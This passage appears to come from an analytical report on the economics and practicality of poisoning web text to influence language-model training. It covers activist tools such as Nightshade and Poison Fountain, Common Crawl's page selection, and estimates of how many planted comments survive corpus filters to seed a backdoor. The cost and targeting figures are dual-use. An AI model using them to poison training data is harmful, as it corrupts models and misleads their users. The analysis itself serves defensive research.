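This made experiments cheap. At the pharmacy campaign's rate, a million emails would bring about 30 visits. For about $160 at the retail price, a spammer could send a million copies each of an old message and a new one. If the new one brought 60 visits, the difference would probably not be luck. Sales were too rare to compare in such a small test, but the spammer could compare visits.

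Feedback can turn a losing attack into a profitable one. In an invented example, one attack method in ten works, a full campaign costs $10,000, and a successful one earns $60,000. An attacker who runs full campaigns blindly loses an average of $4,000 on each. If a $500 trial reliably shows whether a method works, the attacker can run full campaigns only for the methods that do. The average cost per method falls to $1,500, with $500 for the trial and $1,000 for the one-in-ten chance of running a full campaign. The average return is still $6,000, so the attacker makes $4,500 per method and can reuse any that works.

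A seeder is much closer to the blind attacker. Results arrive only when a developer releases a model trained on the pages, which may take years, and each model gives one result for the whole campaign. An attacker would need several hundred trials of each method to tell one that works 10 per cent of the time from one that works 5 per cent. There are far too few major model releases for that, and developers would probably have changed their filters by the time the results came in.

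Attackers can get some feedback earlier. Zhang and colleagues used public records to trace a page from Common Crawl into FineWeb, and an attacker could do the same. Attackers can also run published filters or train small models, as researchers do. These tests might rule out a hopeless campaign, but they can't show what a company's private filters keep or whether the effect survives the company's post-training. In the profit formula, they help estimate *p* and *n* more than *q*.

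The pharmacy records suggest that experience mattered. Affiliates who joined before 2008 brought in 69 per cent of GlavMed's revenue up to April 2010, while those who joined in 2009 or 2010 brought in less than a tenth. The earlier affiliates had more time to make sales, so this doesn't prove that they had learned to sell better, but McCoy and colleagues regarded the top earners as skilled rather than lucky. A seeder who sees only a handful of results a year would probably struggle to acquire comparable skill.

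### Attackers who don't need a profit

Some attackers don't want money. Herley limits the argument to those who do, and leaves open which targets are most at risk from everyone else. A government that wants models to repeat its account of a war doesn't need customers and can easily spend a few tens of thousands of dollars. People who poison data in protest don't need customers either.

A government doesn't need seeding to make money, but it still lacks feedback on whether seeding works. Its officials would struggle to show that seeding was the best use of a propaganda budget. They might continue anyway, because a programme that no one can evaluate is also hard to prove a failure. The economic argument therefore gives little reason to expect governments to stay away.

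Low returns may not keep all the profit-seekers away either. More than a thousand affiliates were active at GlavMed, even though the typical one earned almost nothing. Some may have been experimenting, and others may have hoped to join the few who made millions. If people believe that seeding pays, they will try it even if they are wrong.

Those who think seeding favours the attacker also point out that AI keeps making text cheaper to produce and post. That matters most to campaigns already close to breaking even. In the earlier toy example, a campaign of 12,000 placements at $0.50 each lost $3,240 on average when the effect had a 5 per cent chance of surviving to release. At $0.05 each, it would make about $2,200 on average. But if the chance of survival were only 1 per cent, the campaign would lose about $3,400 even with free placements, because the expected return of about $1,600 wouldn't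 cover the $5,000 cost of preparation.

AI may well reduce the cost of preparation too. But it also makes phishing and other fraud cheaper, so seeding doesn't necessarily become more attractive than the alternatives. If cheap text tempts more people to try seeding, their campaigns will be easier to notice. Herley observes that large-scale attacks alert defenders and attract competitors.

Attackers can earn little and still impose large costs on everyone else. Herley cites an estimate that all the world's spammers earned tens of millions of dollars a year. Levchenko and colleagues describe the anti-spam industry as worth billions. If both figures are about right, the defence cost something like a hundred times what the spammers made.

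## The case for seeding in order to make scraping costlier

Some opponents of AI would consider poisoning a success if it made developers spend more on cleaning scraped data or begin to ask permission, even if it didn't change any model. These opponents include artists whose pictures developers have copied, site owners whose servers crawlers have overloaded, and people who want AI development to stop. Spammers, by contrast, gained nothing from what others spent on fighting spam.

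Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, leads two projects that protect artists' work. In Marketplace's *The “poison pill” that protects artists’ work from AI scraping* (2024), he said the aim is "to raise the price for unauthorized training on scraped data" until companies consider paying artists for licences, and not necessarily to break the models.

Someone who only wants to make scraping costlier succeeds as soon as developers start checking for poison, unlike the attacker in the earlier profit formula. Even a believable rumour of poison might be enough to make developers check.

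Activists who want poison to push developers into buying licences need it to add a cost for every picture, because developers can spread a one-off expense over many pictures. Suppose a developer can scrape and clean 100 million pictures for $200,000 or license them for $5 million (invented figures). If poison forces the developer to build a $1 million detector, scraping costs $1.2 million, still far less than the licence. If every picture needs a five-cent check, scraping costs $5.2 million and the licence becomes the better deal.

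### Strikes, poison and bargaining

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of this kind of pressure. Technology companies depend on data the public produces, which gives the public some power over them. People can use that power by withholding or deleting their data (a data strike), by contributing harmful data (poisoning), or by giving their data to a competitor.

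A small data strike achieves little because models gain less and less from each extra piece of data, so losing a small part of a huge dataset barely affects them. Poison can do damage out of proportion to its volume, which makes it more attractive to a small group. But Vincent and colleagues point out that if the company can detect and delete the poison, the effect is the same as a data strike.

If a developer detects the poison and leaves the pictures alone, that is a good result for an artist who never wanted to be in the dataset. It is much less useful for bargaining, because a developer that can manage without the pictures has no reason to pay for them. Detected poison gives activists leverage only if many people take part or the material is hard to replace.

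Vincent later turned to organised negotiation in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025). The three start from the fact that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Its producers earn a return only if there is a barrier to copying or use, such as copyright, secrecy or the difficulty of extracting what is useful, and AI is removing much of that difficulty. They want journalists, researchers and artists to form organisations that negotiate with AI companies, and to publish in ways that stop companies from training on their work without a deal.

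Poison could be one obstacle to scraping, although the proposals for such obstacles rely on organisations and changes in the law. Nobody can promise that thousands of strangers who publish poison independently will stop once a developer agrees to terms, the way a union can promise to end a strike. A developer that pays one group may therefore still have to remove the others' poison from its data.

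### What the tools are for

The best-known tools differ in what they protect and in whether a developer can avoid them. The last column of this table shows how many times each came up in the Reddit posts about anti-AI actions that Zhang and colleagues studied.

| Tool | Released or announced | What it does | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | March 2023 | Alters an artist's pictures so that a model can't easily copy the style | 446 |
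| Nightshade | January 2024 | Alters pictures so that a model trained on them confuses one thing with another | 465 |
| Nepenthes | January 2025 | Traps crawlers in an endless maze of slow, meaningless pages | 8 |
| Iocaine | January 2025 | Diverts unwanted crawlers from a site to generated junk | 3 |
| Poison Fountain | January 2026 | Supplies crawlers with readable text and code that contain errors | 64 |

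Glaze and Nightshade both alter pictures in ways that people can barely see. Glaze protects an individual artist from imitators, while Nightshade targets the large models that companies train on millions of scraped pictures. In Zhao's example, a model asked for a cow draws a 1960s Ford Bronco. According to Zhang and colleagues, fewer than 100 altered pictures can corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. However, later research found that such protections weaken once developers adapt their training or enlarge the pictures first. Nightshade suits the licensing argument well because the artist keeps the clean original and can sell access to it.

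Tarpits began as a defence against spam, and site owners now use them against crawlers. The pseudonymous creator of Nepenthes, one such tarpit, started work on it after Facebook's crawler made more than 30 million requests to the creator's site, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*. The creator wanted to give "teeth" to robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone but that they can ignore. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* reports that people can also use Nepenthes "offensively", to waste crawlers' time and computing power rather than to protect a site.

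If a tarpit traps only crawlers that ignore robots.txt, AI developers can avoid it by complying with the file. But when Zhang and colleagues checked the public maze run by Nepenthes' developer, its robots.txt file disallowed only the download folders, so a crawler that complied with it could still enter the maze.

Iocaine's documentation describes a more modest purpose, which is to reduce the load that crawlers put on a site without troubling ordinary visitors. A site owner who saves on bandwidth benefits immediately, whatever happens to the AI company.

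Poison Fountain fits the cost argument least well, since its website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Site owners take part by steering crawlers from their own pages to the project's poisoned material. An anonymous insider told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies and that AI had spread too widely to be stopped, which left only "weapons".

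No licence fee would satisfy someone with that aim. Individual site owners may still use the service to bargain, since they could show real pages to a company that pays and poison to one that doesn't. The service itself doesn't distinguish between the two, and Zhang and colleagues found that it returned generated text even when they requested its robots.txt file.

### Who takes part

Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts made in 25 Reddit communities between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. They narrowed these to 23,913 with a keyword search for known tools and actions, then used a language model to identify 3,312 that proposed, shared or seriously discussed a concrete action against AI. Only 151 of the 3,312, or 4.6 per cent, concerned data poisoning. Nightshade mostly fell under image cloaking, a separate and far more popular category.

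Most of these people only talked about the tools. Of 465 threads about nine of them, 57 contained a claim that someone had deployed one. Far more people have joined what *Data Leverage* calls a data strike, in which they withhold data instead of poisoning it. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers.

But the Reddit count may miss much recent interest, because the 25 communities do not include r/poisonai, a group that spreads false stories for AI systems to repeat. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that what seems to be the same group gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. Following a group takes one click, so this growth is weak evidence of how many people post poison, but it does suggest that people are interested in the idea.

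Joining in is also easy. *Data Leverage* rated poisoning as harder to take up than a strike, because it takes time and often technical skill, but described a hypothetical platform that would give volunteers ready-made poison. Poison Fountain is close to such a platform. Its developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect without any work by participating site owners.

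The drawback is that the project depends heavily on that developer, who wrote 53.6 per cent of the posts with a known author in its Reddit community and 22.9 per cent of the comments. If the developer lost interest, every participating site would lose its supply of new poison. Zhang and colleagues found output from three publicly disclosed sources in Common Crawl, and the tools' developers ran all three.

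Many potential recruits also have doubts. Of the threads in anti-AI communities that announced a new tool, 46.1 per cent contained some scepticism. In Poison Fountain's own community the figure was 16.3 per cent, while 39.5 per cent of threads claimed that the poison worked. Across 43 threads that made testable claims about text and code tools, 11 said the output would get past developers' filters and 16 expected the filters to remove it. (The answer varies by filter and by type of content.)

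### How much a tarpit wastes

Zhang and colleagues measured how well a tarpit holds a crawler by running one, Iocaine, on their own machine and sending a crawler into it. They compared it with a fixed site of real text that had pages of similar size with as many links. The crawler finished the fixed site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, each request turned up an average of 4.37 new addresses, so the queue grew by more than three for every page the crawler fetched. When the team stopped it at 1,500 requests, 5,053 addresses were still waiting.

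A crawler without limits would therefore never stop requesting pages. Developers can cap the number of pages fetched per site, but real crawlers still fetch enormous amounts of junk. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website for an invented company that had a practically endless supply of generated pages and made no attempt to slow or block bots. In five months, the site served a billion requests for about 969 million different addresses. Silvers attributes 248 million of those requests to Alibaba, 151 million to OpenAI's main crawler, 97 million to Tencent and 63 million to Anthropic.

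Each wasted request costs a crawler's owner very little, so even a billion of them add up to a small sum. At its busiest, Silvers' site sent about 1,500 pages per second at 1.5 gigabits per second before compression, or roughly 125 kilobytes per page. A billion pages of that size come to 125 terabytes. If fetching and storing a terabyte cost $50 (an invented price), the whole experiment would have cost the crawlers' owners about $6,250 between them. Even at ten times that price, the total would be trivial for companies of this size.

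The host has to send every page the crawler receives, so the host has costs too. Alibaba's crawler overwhelmed Silvers' server, and Silvers relied on donated computing power and network capacity. Slow tarpits such as Nepenthes use less bandwidth for each hour they hold a crawler, but a well-designed crawler can fetch from other sites while it waits. The United Nations University suggests that widespread tarpits could push AI companies to ask permission or pay, but warns that the strain on servers and the energy use may outweigh the benefits. If tarpits raise developers' costs much, they probably do so through the junk they leave in the data rather than the time they waste.

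### Easy to block, and not only developers get hurt

Activists have to advertise to find recruits, and developers can read the same posts. All three sources that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl had appeared in community posts, and the researchers suggest that developers use such posts as a warning. Blocking a known address is a one-off expense, which gives activists little leverage. Blocking works less well when ordinary websites pass on Poison Fountain's material without announcing it. The service also generates new text for every request, so developers can't recognise a page by comparing it with a known copy. But a campaign that stays quiet enough to avoid blocking will find it harder to attract volunteers.

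The harm may also fall on the wrong people. After members of r/poisonai repeatedly posted that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies, AI answers on the search engine DuckDuckGo told users in June 2026 that Vance had died and had fatally infected President Trump (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*). DuckDuckGo is a smaller company that promotes privacy and relies on other firms' models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The false answers misled ordinary users but probably did nothing to make those models worse or costlier to train, because the error was almost certainly a failure of live retrieval.

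Small developers are also exposed, because a university group that trains one open model can't spread the cost of a new filter over many products as a company with a large data team can. The Nepenthes page in FineWeb, for instance, could reach anyone who trains on that corpus. Poison that pushes developers towards licences could even help the largest companies, which can best afford them. *Data Leverage* also warns of harm to systems that improve accessibility, block hate speech or support medical decisions, and notes that poisoning may break computer abuse or fraud laws.

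Against the objection that developers will adapt, Zhao argued that security is always a contest of this kind, and that a measure can raise the other side's costs without being permanent. Zhao also argued that creators had no better option, because they could only join an opt-out list and hope that companies respected it, with no way to check. Activists can add that developers can avoid poisoned data by not taking material without permission.

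That reply is persuasive for Nightshade, since artists alter only their own work and a developer can avoid the problem by not using the work or by buying a clean copy. It is weaker for false news on a public forum, which can mislead readers who haven't taken anything from anyone. Poison Fountain's members would presumably accept more of this harm because they believe the alternative is a threat to humanity, but their case then depends on that belief rather than on the price of scraping.

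It will be hard to tell whether the pressure works, because AI companies also face copyright lawsuits over scraped material and may start buying licences for that reason. Observers could attribute some of the change to poisoning only if developers disclosed how much they spend on removing poison, or if they paid more for clean copies of material that activists had poisoned than for similar unpoisoned material.

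## Whether and when a crawler collects a seeded page

A seeded page can't change a model, or add to a developer's cleaning costs, until a crawler fetches it. People who think seeding favours the attacker treat every new crawl as another free chance to get the page collected, while sceptics argue that the attacker can't control or easily predict whether that will happen. Most of the evidence comes from Common Crawl, which publishes its methods and results. AI companies disclose much less about their own crawlers.

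### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl collects a new sample of the web roughly every month. In the mailing-list thread *CC as % of the web?* (2025), Common Crawl's Rich Skrenta called the sample "by no means comprehensive". Web researcher Henry Thompson replied that the archive's share of the web is practically zero, because sites can now generate an unlimited number of pages on request.

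Sebastian Nagel, one of the archive's engineers, explained how the crawler selects pages in *Common Crawl* (2023), a set of slides for language researchers. A typical crawl held 3 billion pages, which linked to more than 25 billion different addresses. The crawler's list for one month had room for about 4 billion addresses, and it fetched about 3 billion of them successfully. The rest failed, for example because the page was missing or the site's robots.txt file forbade the visit.

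Common Crawl chooses among the candidates by ranking domains by harmonic centrality. A domain scores one point for every other domain that links to it directly, half a point for every domain two links away, a third for every domain three links away, and so on. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* explains that this score is harder for spammers to inflate with artificial links than PageRank, the better-known measure.

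A domain's rank determines how many of its addresses the crawler samples, as Nagel confirmed in Hugo Stegrell's thread *Mixture of questions* (2023). In 2022, a top domain could supply up to 35 million addresses. The limit was 1,000 for any domain that ranked below 64 millionth place or that the crawler had never seen, so someone who published 10,000 pages on one new domain could have got at most a tenth of them into a single crawl. Each ranking is based on three monthly crawls and is used for the next three, so a site that gains links may wait months for a larger allowance.

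Spammers have still got large amounts of text into the archive. In October 2017 the crawler ran into a cluster of linked spam sites and captured 56 million pages from 70,000 domains, about 1.5 per cent of that month's crawl. Common Crawl responded by limiting subdomains and trying to detect and block the worst clusters. According to Nagel, once the engineers identify part of a cluster, they can easily find the rest by following its links. Adding more linked pages therefore wouldn't stop them from being found and blocked together, although a campaign of a few hundred pages would be much less conspicuous than one of 56 million.

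Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so it collects text planted on someone else's site only if that site doesn't block the crawler. Nagel notes that significant parts of the web, such as social media, are missing as a result. The cheap social media accounts in the Cambridge index would therefore give a poisoner little access to Common Crawl, though developers may get social media text in other ways, such as licensing. Some sites that admit the crawler still block it from their comment threads.

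### How often the crawler returns

Common Crawl's monthly crawls were smaller in mid-2026 than a year earlier. *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025) reported 2.42 billion pages, and *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2025) reported 2.61 billion. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reported 2.10 billion, and *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reported 2.14 billion.

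| Crawl | Pages | Domains | Addresses never visited before | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.42 billion | 39.0 million | 763 million | 32% |
| October 2025 | 2.61 billion | 38.5 million | 747 million | 29% |
| June 2026 | 2.10 billion | 33.6 million | 479 million | 23% |
| August 2026 | 2.14 billion | 33.1 million | 700 million | 33% |

In these four crawls, between 23 and 33 per cent of the pages came from addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before, though some of those pages may be years old. The rest were return visits. Common Crawl (2026) explained in a blog post that its crawler estimates how fast each page changes and visits unchanging pages less and less often, which leaves more capacity for new pages. Search Engine Journal reported that one site owner, Suganthan Mohanadasan, found 42 of the site's 97 pages in a July crawl. The other 55 may still be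 in earlier crawls. One article had appeared in only one of the previous 12 crawls.

This matters most to an attacker who adds a comment to an existing page, because the crawler has to come back after the comment goes up. If the page has rarely changed, that could take a long time. Graf and colleagues did not account for this step when they calculated an inclusion probability of 0.13 per cent, because they simulated comments on a sample of pages that Common Crawl had already captured. If the crawler returned in time to only half of such pages, the true probability would be half as large and the attacker would need twice as many attempts.

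Some pages also disappear before a crawler reaches them. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, estimated how often this happens from the overlap between successive crawls. Their model assumes that new pages replace those that disappear. For an archive that crawled German academic sites twice a year, they estimated that each crawl captured 51% of the available pages and that 62% of all pages survived until the next crawl, apart from a small core of permanent pages.

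With those figures, a new page has a 51 per cent chance of capture in the first crawl. If the crawler misses it, the page must survive for about six months to get another chance. Adding up all the later chances gives:

**Chance of capture before the page disappears = c / (1 − α × (1 − c)) = 0.51 / (1 − 0.62 × 0.49) ≈ 73 per cent**

The other 27 per cent would disappear first. Attackers can keep their own sites online, so this risk mainly applies to text on other people's sites, where moderators can delete it.

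The 73 per cent figure does not apply to Common Crawl, which works differently. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano estimate Common Crawl's coverage only for domains. They estimate that a core of about 40 per cent of domains appears in every crawl, and that each crawl covers about 78 per cent. These figures are a poor guide to whether a crawl collects a particular page, because it can include a domain and miss most of its pages. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026), an earlier paper on the method, cautions that such figures reflect how the operators set up their crawler, not every page it could theoretically reach.

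### The AI companies' own crawlers

A developer with its own crawler doesn't have to follow Common Crawl's ranking or its monthly schedule. On Silvers's website of endless generated pages, OpenAI's main crawler averaged about a million requests a day, and only about 3 per cent of all bot requests were repeat visits. Because the site always had new addresses, the low repeat rate doesn't show how soon a crawler would return to an ordinary page. But the traffic suggests that at least some commercial crawlers have no strict limit on how much they take from an unimportant site.

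Some of these crawlers seem to obey robots.txt more than others. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) reviews earlier tests. One found that the major AI crawlers generally complied, while another found only moderate compliance, partly because other bots were using the AI crawlers' names. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put test files on their own servers and found that compliance varied by type of bot. After the press reported in June 2024 that the crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company, was ignoring robots.txt, 26 news sites that had allowed it partial access banned it completely the next month.

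### A web that is closing

The best-known audit of these restrictions, *Consent in Crisis* (2024) by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined 14,000 websites whose text appears in widely used training corpora. According to a summary of the audit in *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new system of consent and payment, the share of text in these corpora that came from sites restricting AI crawlers rose from almost zero in April 2023 to more than 5 per cent a year later. For text from the most actively maintained domains, the share rose to more than a quarter.

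The share of reputable news sites that banned at least one AI crawler rose from 23 per cent in September 2023 to 50 per cent in January 2024. It then rose more slowly, to nearly 60 per cent by May 2025, according to Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues.

Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, so some sites also refuse to send them pages. In July 2025, Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, and began testing a system that charges crawlers for each page. It also announced that the robots.txt files it manages would list separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training, as *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* reports. Other sites want AI systems to find them. Among AI crawlers, OpenAI's GPTBot is both the most often banned by name and the most often explicitly allowed, according to *terms.txt*.

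### Does this leave more room for poison?

An attacker's own site will always let crawlers in. If careful publishers block them, manipulated text could make up a larger share of what crawlers can still collect. The closest evidence is Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' comparison of 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable sites banned at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. In May 2025, 48 per cent of reputable sites banned Common Crawl's crawler, compared with 3 per cent of misinformation sites.

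If a corpus drew equally on every site and had five reputable sites for each misinformation site, roughly the ratio in the sample, misinformation sites would supply 17 per cent of its text. That share would rise to 27 per cent if the crawler obeyed all the bans.

The shift in actual training corpora may be smaller. When the researchers requested pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused, so active blocking of that crawler did not show the gap found in robots.txt rules. Corpus builders can also use archives from before the bans, which still contain the newspapers' older articles. It remains uncertain whether corpora have shifted, because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine training data and none of these studies compares a corpus from before the restrictions with one from after.

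Not every attacker would gain if honest sites blocked crawlers. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested needed about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the corpus, so removing honest pages wouldn't make that attack easier. Belief manipulation could become easier, because the planted claims would compete with fewer honest pages on the same subject. An attacker who relies on other people's sites loses opportunities whenever one of those sites blocks crawlers.

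### From publication to release

Once Common Crawl has captured a page, developers can get it quickly. The August 2026 crawl ran from 7 to 20 August and Common Crawl released it on 24 August, so every page was available within about two and a half weeks of capture.

The earlier wait, from publication to capture, is much harder to measure. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, studied the last-modified dates that servers send with pages. Only about 17 per cent of captured pages had one. Among dated pages captured on two days in September 2023, 53 per cent had a date matching the exact second of the crawler's visit, and 70 per cent had one within three seconds of it. Those dates show when a server generated the page, but its author may have written the text years earlier.

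The longest delay can come after a crawler captures the page. For example, at least a year and a half passed between *CuraWeb*'s last snapshot and its release. Training, post-training and testing then take more time before a model reaches users.

The knowledge cutoff that a developer announces for a model can be a poor guide to the age of its training text. *Dated Data* (2024), by Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, compared how well models predicted older and newer versions of the same Wikipedia articles, since a model usually predicts text better if it has trained on it. The version a model predicted best was often older than the model's stated cutoff. The paper attributes this to recent Common Crawl archives containing a lot of old text, and to deduplication missing copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can end up in one corpus.

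Getting a page online before the stated cutoff isn't enough for a poisoner, because recent text may make up only a small part of the corpus. If someone corrects a page or a moderator deletes a planted comment after the crawler has visited, the archived copy doesn't change.

### Repeated chances from old archives

Corpus builders return to old archives because each one contains mostly different pages. Thompson notes that a 2019 crawl and a 2023 crawl had less than 0.4 per cent of their pages in common. *RedPajama* (2024) describes a public corpus whose builders combined crawls going back to at least 2014. They removed duplicates working from the newest crawl to the oldest, so if a page appeared several times, they generally kept the most recent copy.

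Several captures of the same page therefore don't produce several poisoned documents, at least when deduplication works. But a page captured once can become a candidate for many corpora over the following years, at no further cost to the attacker. Its chances of inclusion fall somewhat with age, since Nagel reports that people who download Common Crawl data generally prefer recent crawls.

The earlier toy campaign shows what this could be worth. The attacker spends $11,000 at the start on 12,000 placements, and a released model that carries the effect would pay $200,000. All the figures are invented, and the example makes these further assumptions:

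- A developer builds one new corpus a year and releases a model from it within that year.
- Each corpus has a 40 per cent chance of containing enough of the seeded pages, independently of the others.
- There is a 10 per cent chance that the poison is of a kind that survives post-training. If it is, it survives in every model, and otherwise in none.
- The attacker is paid only once, and each year of waiting reduces the value of the payment by a fifth.

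If the first corpus is the attacker's only chance, the expected return is 0.4 × 0.1 × $200,000 × 0.8 = $6,400. A second corpus matters only if the first fails, so it adds 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1 × $200,000 × 0.64 = $3,072. The last column shows the result if everything happens a year later.

| Number of yearly corpora | Chance that at least one contains enough pages | Expected profit | Expected profit with an extra year's delay |
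|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | −$4,600 | −$5,880 |
| 2 | 64% | −$1,528 | −$3,422 |
| 3 | 78% | −$53 | −$2,243 |
| 4 | 87% | $654 | −$1,677 |
| No limit | Nearly 100% | $1,308 | −$1,154 |

Repeated chances turn a losing campaign into a slightly profitable one, but only after four years. With one extra year's delay, the campaign loses money no matter how many corpora follow. Later corpora add little because the attacker waits longer for them and they matter only if all the earlier ones failed.

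The result depends heavily on whether the poison's survival in one corpus is independent of its survival in others. If every corpus used the same filters on the same archives, a campaign that failed in the first year would fail every year, and the expected loss would stay at $4,600. If instead the poison had an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving in each new model, a campaign with no time limit would make about $16,600 on average. Developers change their methods, so the true figure is probably between these two.

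Developers who train on old archives also have more time to react. A company that learns of a poisoned domain years after the crawl can still remove the domain from every snapshot it uses before training its next model, so a campaign that needs four years to become profitable has to go unnoticed for that whole time.

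## How much seeded text survives the cleaning of a corpus

Corpus builders discard most of the pages that a crawler captures before they reach a model. Two studies from 2026 examined how this cleaning affects planted text. Graf and colleagues simulated comments on other people's pages and calculated how many would survive, and their result suggests that seeding could be practical. Zhang and colleagues, however, searched real crawls for the output of existing anti-AI tools and found very little.

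### The odds for one comment

Graf and colleagues' method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities. To estimate how many pages accept a comment, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and detected comments on 3.4 per cent. To test extraction, they replaced existing comments on archived pages with planted ones, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran an extraction tool that kept the planted text 71.9 per cent of the time. They then applied the filters behind Dolma 3, the public corpus used to train the open model Olmo 3, and 5.5 per cent of the pages passed. They posted nothing on live sites, to avoid harming anyone.

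| Step | Share that passes | Share of all sampled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The result is about one success in 750 attempts. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent, but the three probabilities multiply to 0.13.) To get 250 documents into the corpus, enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly drawn pages on average. A 95 per cent chance of reaching 250 takes about 210,000 attempts if the pages succeed independently. At the earlier price of five euro cents per comment, 190,000 attempts cost about €9,500.

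Most of the rejected pages would have failed even without the planted comments. With the original comments left in place, 7.2 per cent of pages passed the filters, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. Whether a planted comment survives therefore depends mostly on the page around it. This helps the attacker in one respect, because thousands of unrelated pages fail for unrelated reasons, so the failures are nearly independent. But a developer who stripped comments from every page would remove all the planted comments at once.

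Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of Dolma 3. The 0.13 per cent figure measures how much of the web is exposed, which is far more than one attacker could use. According to Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025), the crawl held 2.16 billion pages. An attacker would have to comment on more than 70 million of them to reach the full 0.13 per cent.

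### What counts as an attempt

An attacker can skip the first step by posting only on pages that are certain to accept a comment, rather than picking pages at random. The chance of inclusion per attempt then rises to about 4 per cent, so 250 inclusions take about 6,300 attempts.

However, many pages with comments require an account to post. In a second scan, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comment systems, of which 84,429 (22.6 per cent) let people post without creating an account. The table shows how the required number of attempts changes with these assumptions. The last column uses an invented figure of one comment in 20 still being on the page when the crawler arrives.

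| Pages the attacker tries | Pages that accept the comment | Chance of inclusion | Attempts for 250 documents | Attempts if one comment in 20 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | All that carry comments | 0.13% | 190,000 | 3.8 million |
| Drawn at random | Only those open without an account | 0.03% | 820,000 | 16.4 million |
| Known to carry comments | Only those open without an account | 0.9% | 28,000 | 560,000 |
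| Known to be open without an account | All | 4.0% | 6,300 | 126,000 |

The highest count in the fourth column is 130 times the lowest, although all four counts use the same survival rates. Checking whether a page takes comments is presumably cheaper than posting one, so a competent attacker would end up nearer the bottom of the table. But pages that let anybody post may attract more spam, and filters may remove more of them as a result. The survival rates are for comment pages in general, so they don't show whether this happens.

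The two scans are also hard to reconcile. The second covered 100 of the crawl's 100,000 files, and Common Crawl's totals imply an average of about 21,600 pages per file. If those 100 files were typical, about 17 per cent of pages had a comment system, five times the share in the main estimate, and 3.9 per cent allowed comments without an account. The scans evidently counted different things. The estimate of 190,000 attempts is about right if the main estimate's 3.4 per cent is close to the share of pages that allow comments without an account, but 820,000 is more accurate if it is the share of pages with any comments.

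### Losses that the estimate leaves out

Graf and colleagues replaced comments that had already appeared on a page, so their simulation begins after any spam check. They acknowledge that sites may have bot protections that aren't visible in an archived copy. The crawler also has to return after the comment goes up and before a moderator deletes it.

If, for example, a tenth of the comments got past the spam check and half of those stayed up until the crawler returned, one in 20 would survive. At five cents an attempt, the campaign would then cost between about €6,300 and €820,000, depending on the row of the table, compared with about €320 to €41,000 without those losses. Nobody has published either rate for comments of this kind, and the two rates affect the total more than anything in the filters.

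A page that passes the filters may not appear exactly once in training. *Olmo 3* (2025) repeats its higher-quality documents, so a planted comment on a well-written page could appear several times. It also removes repeated passages within documents, whereas Graf and colleagues' deduplication test compared whole documents.

Which pages survive also depends on the developer's extraction tool. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three common extraction tools over the same crawled pages and then applied identical filters. Only 39 per cent of the pages that survived did so under more than one tool. The volume of text varied much less, with the three versions containing 193, 135 and 124 billion tokens in one test. Another developer's inclusion rate might therefore be fairly close to Dolma 3's even if a largely different set of pages gets in, so the attacker would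 have a partly fresh chance with each developer. The paper recommends keeping every page that survives under any of the tools, because this yielded up to 71 per cent more text without hurting the models. A developer who did this would presumably take in more planted text.

### Advertisements, refinement and rewriting

Graf and colleagues found that programmatic advertisements, the kind that automated exchanges place, don't reach the extracted text. If they did, a poisoner could seed thousands of sites by buying advertising space, without dealing with the sites' owners, and seeding would have a market price.

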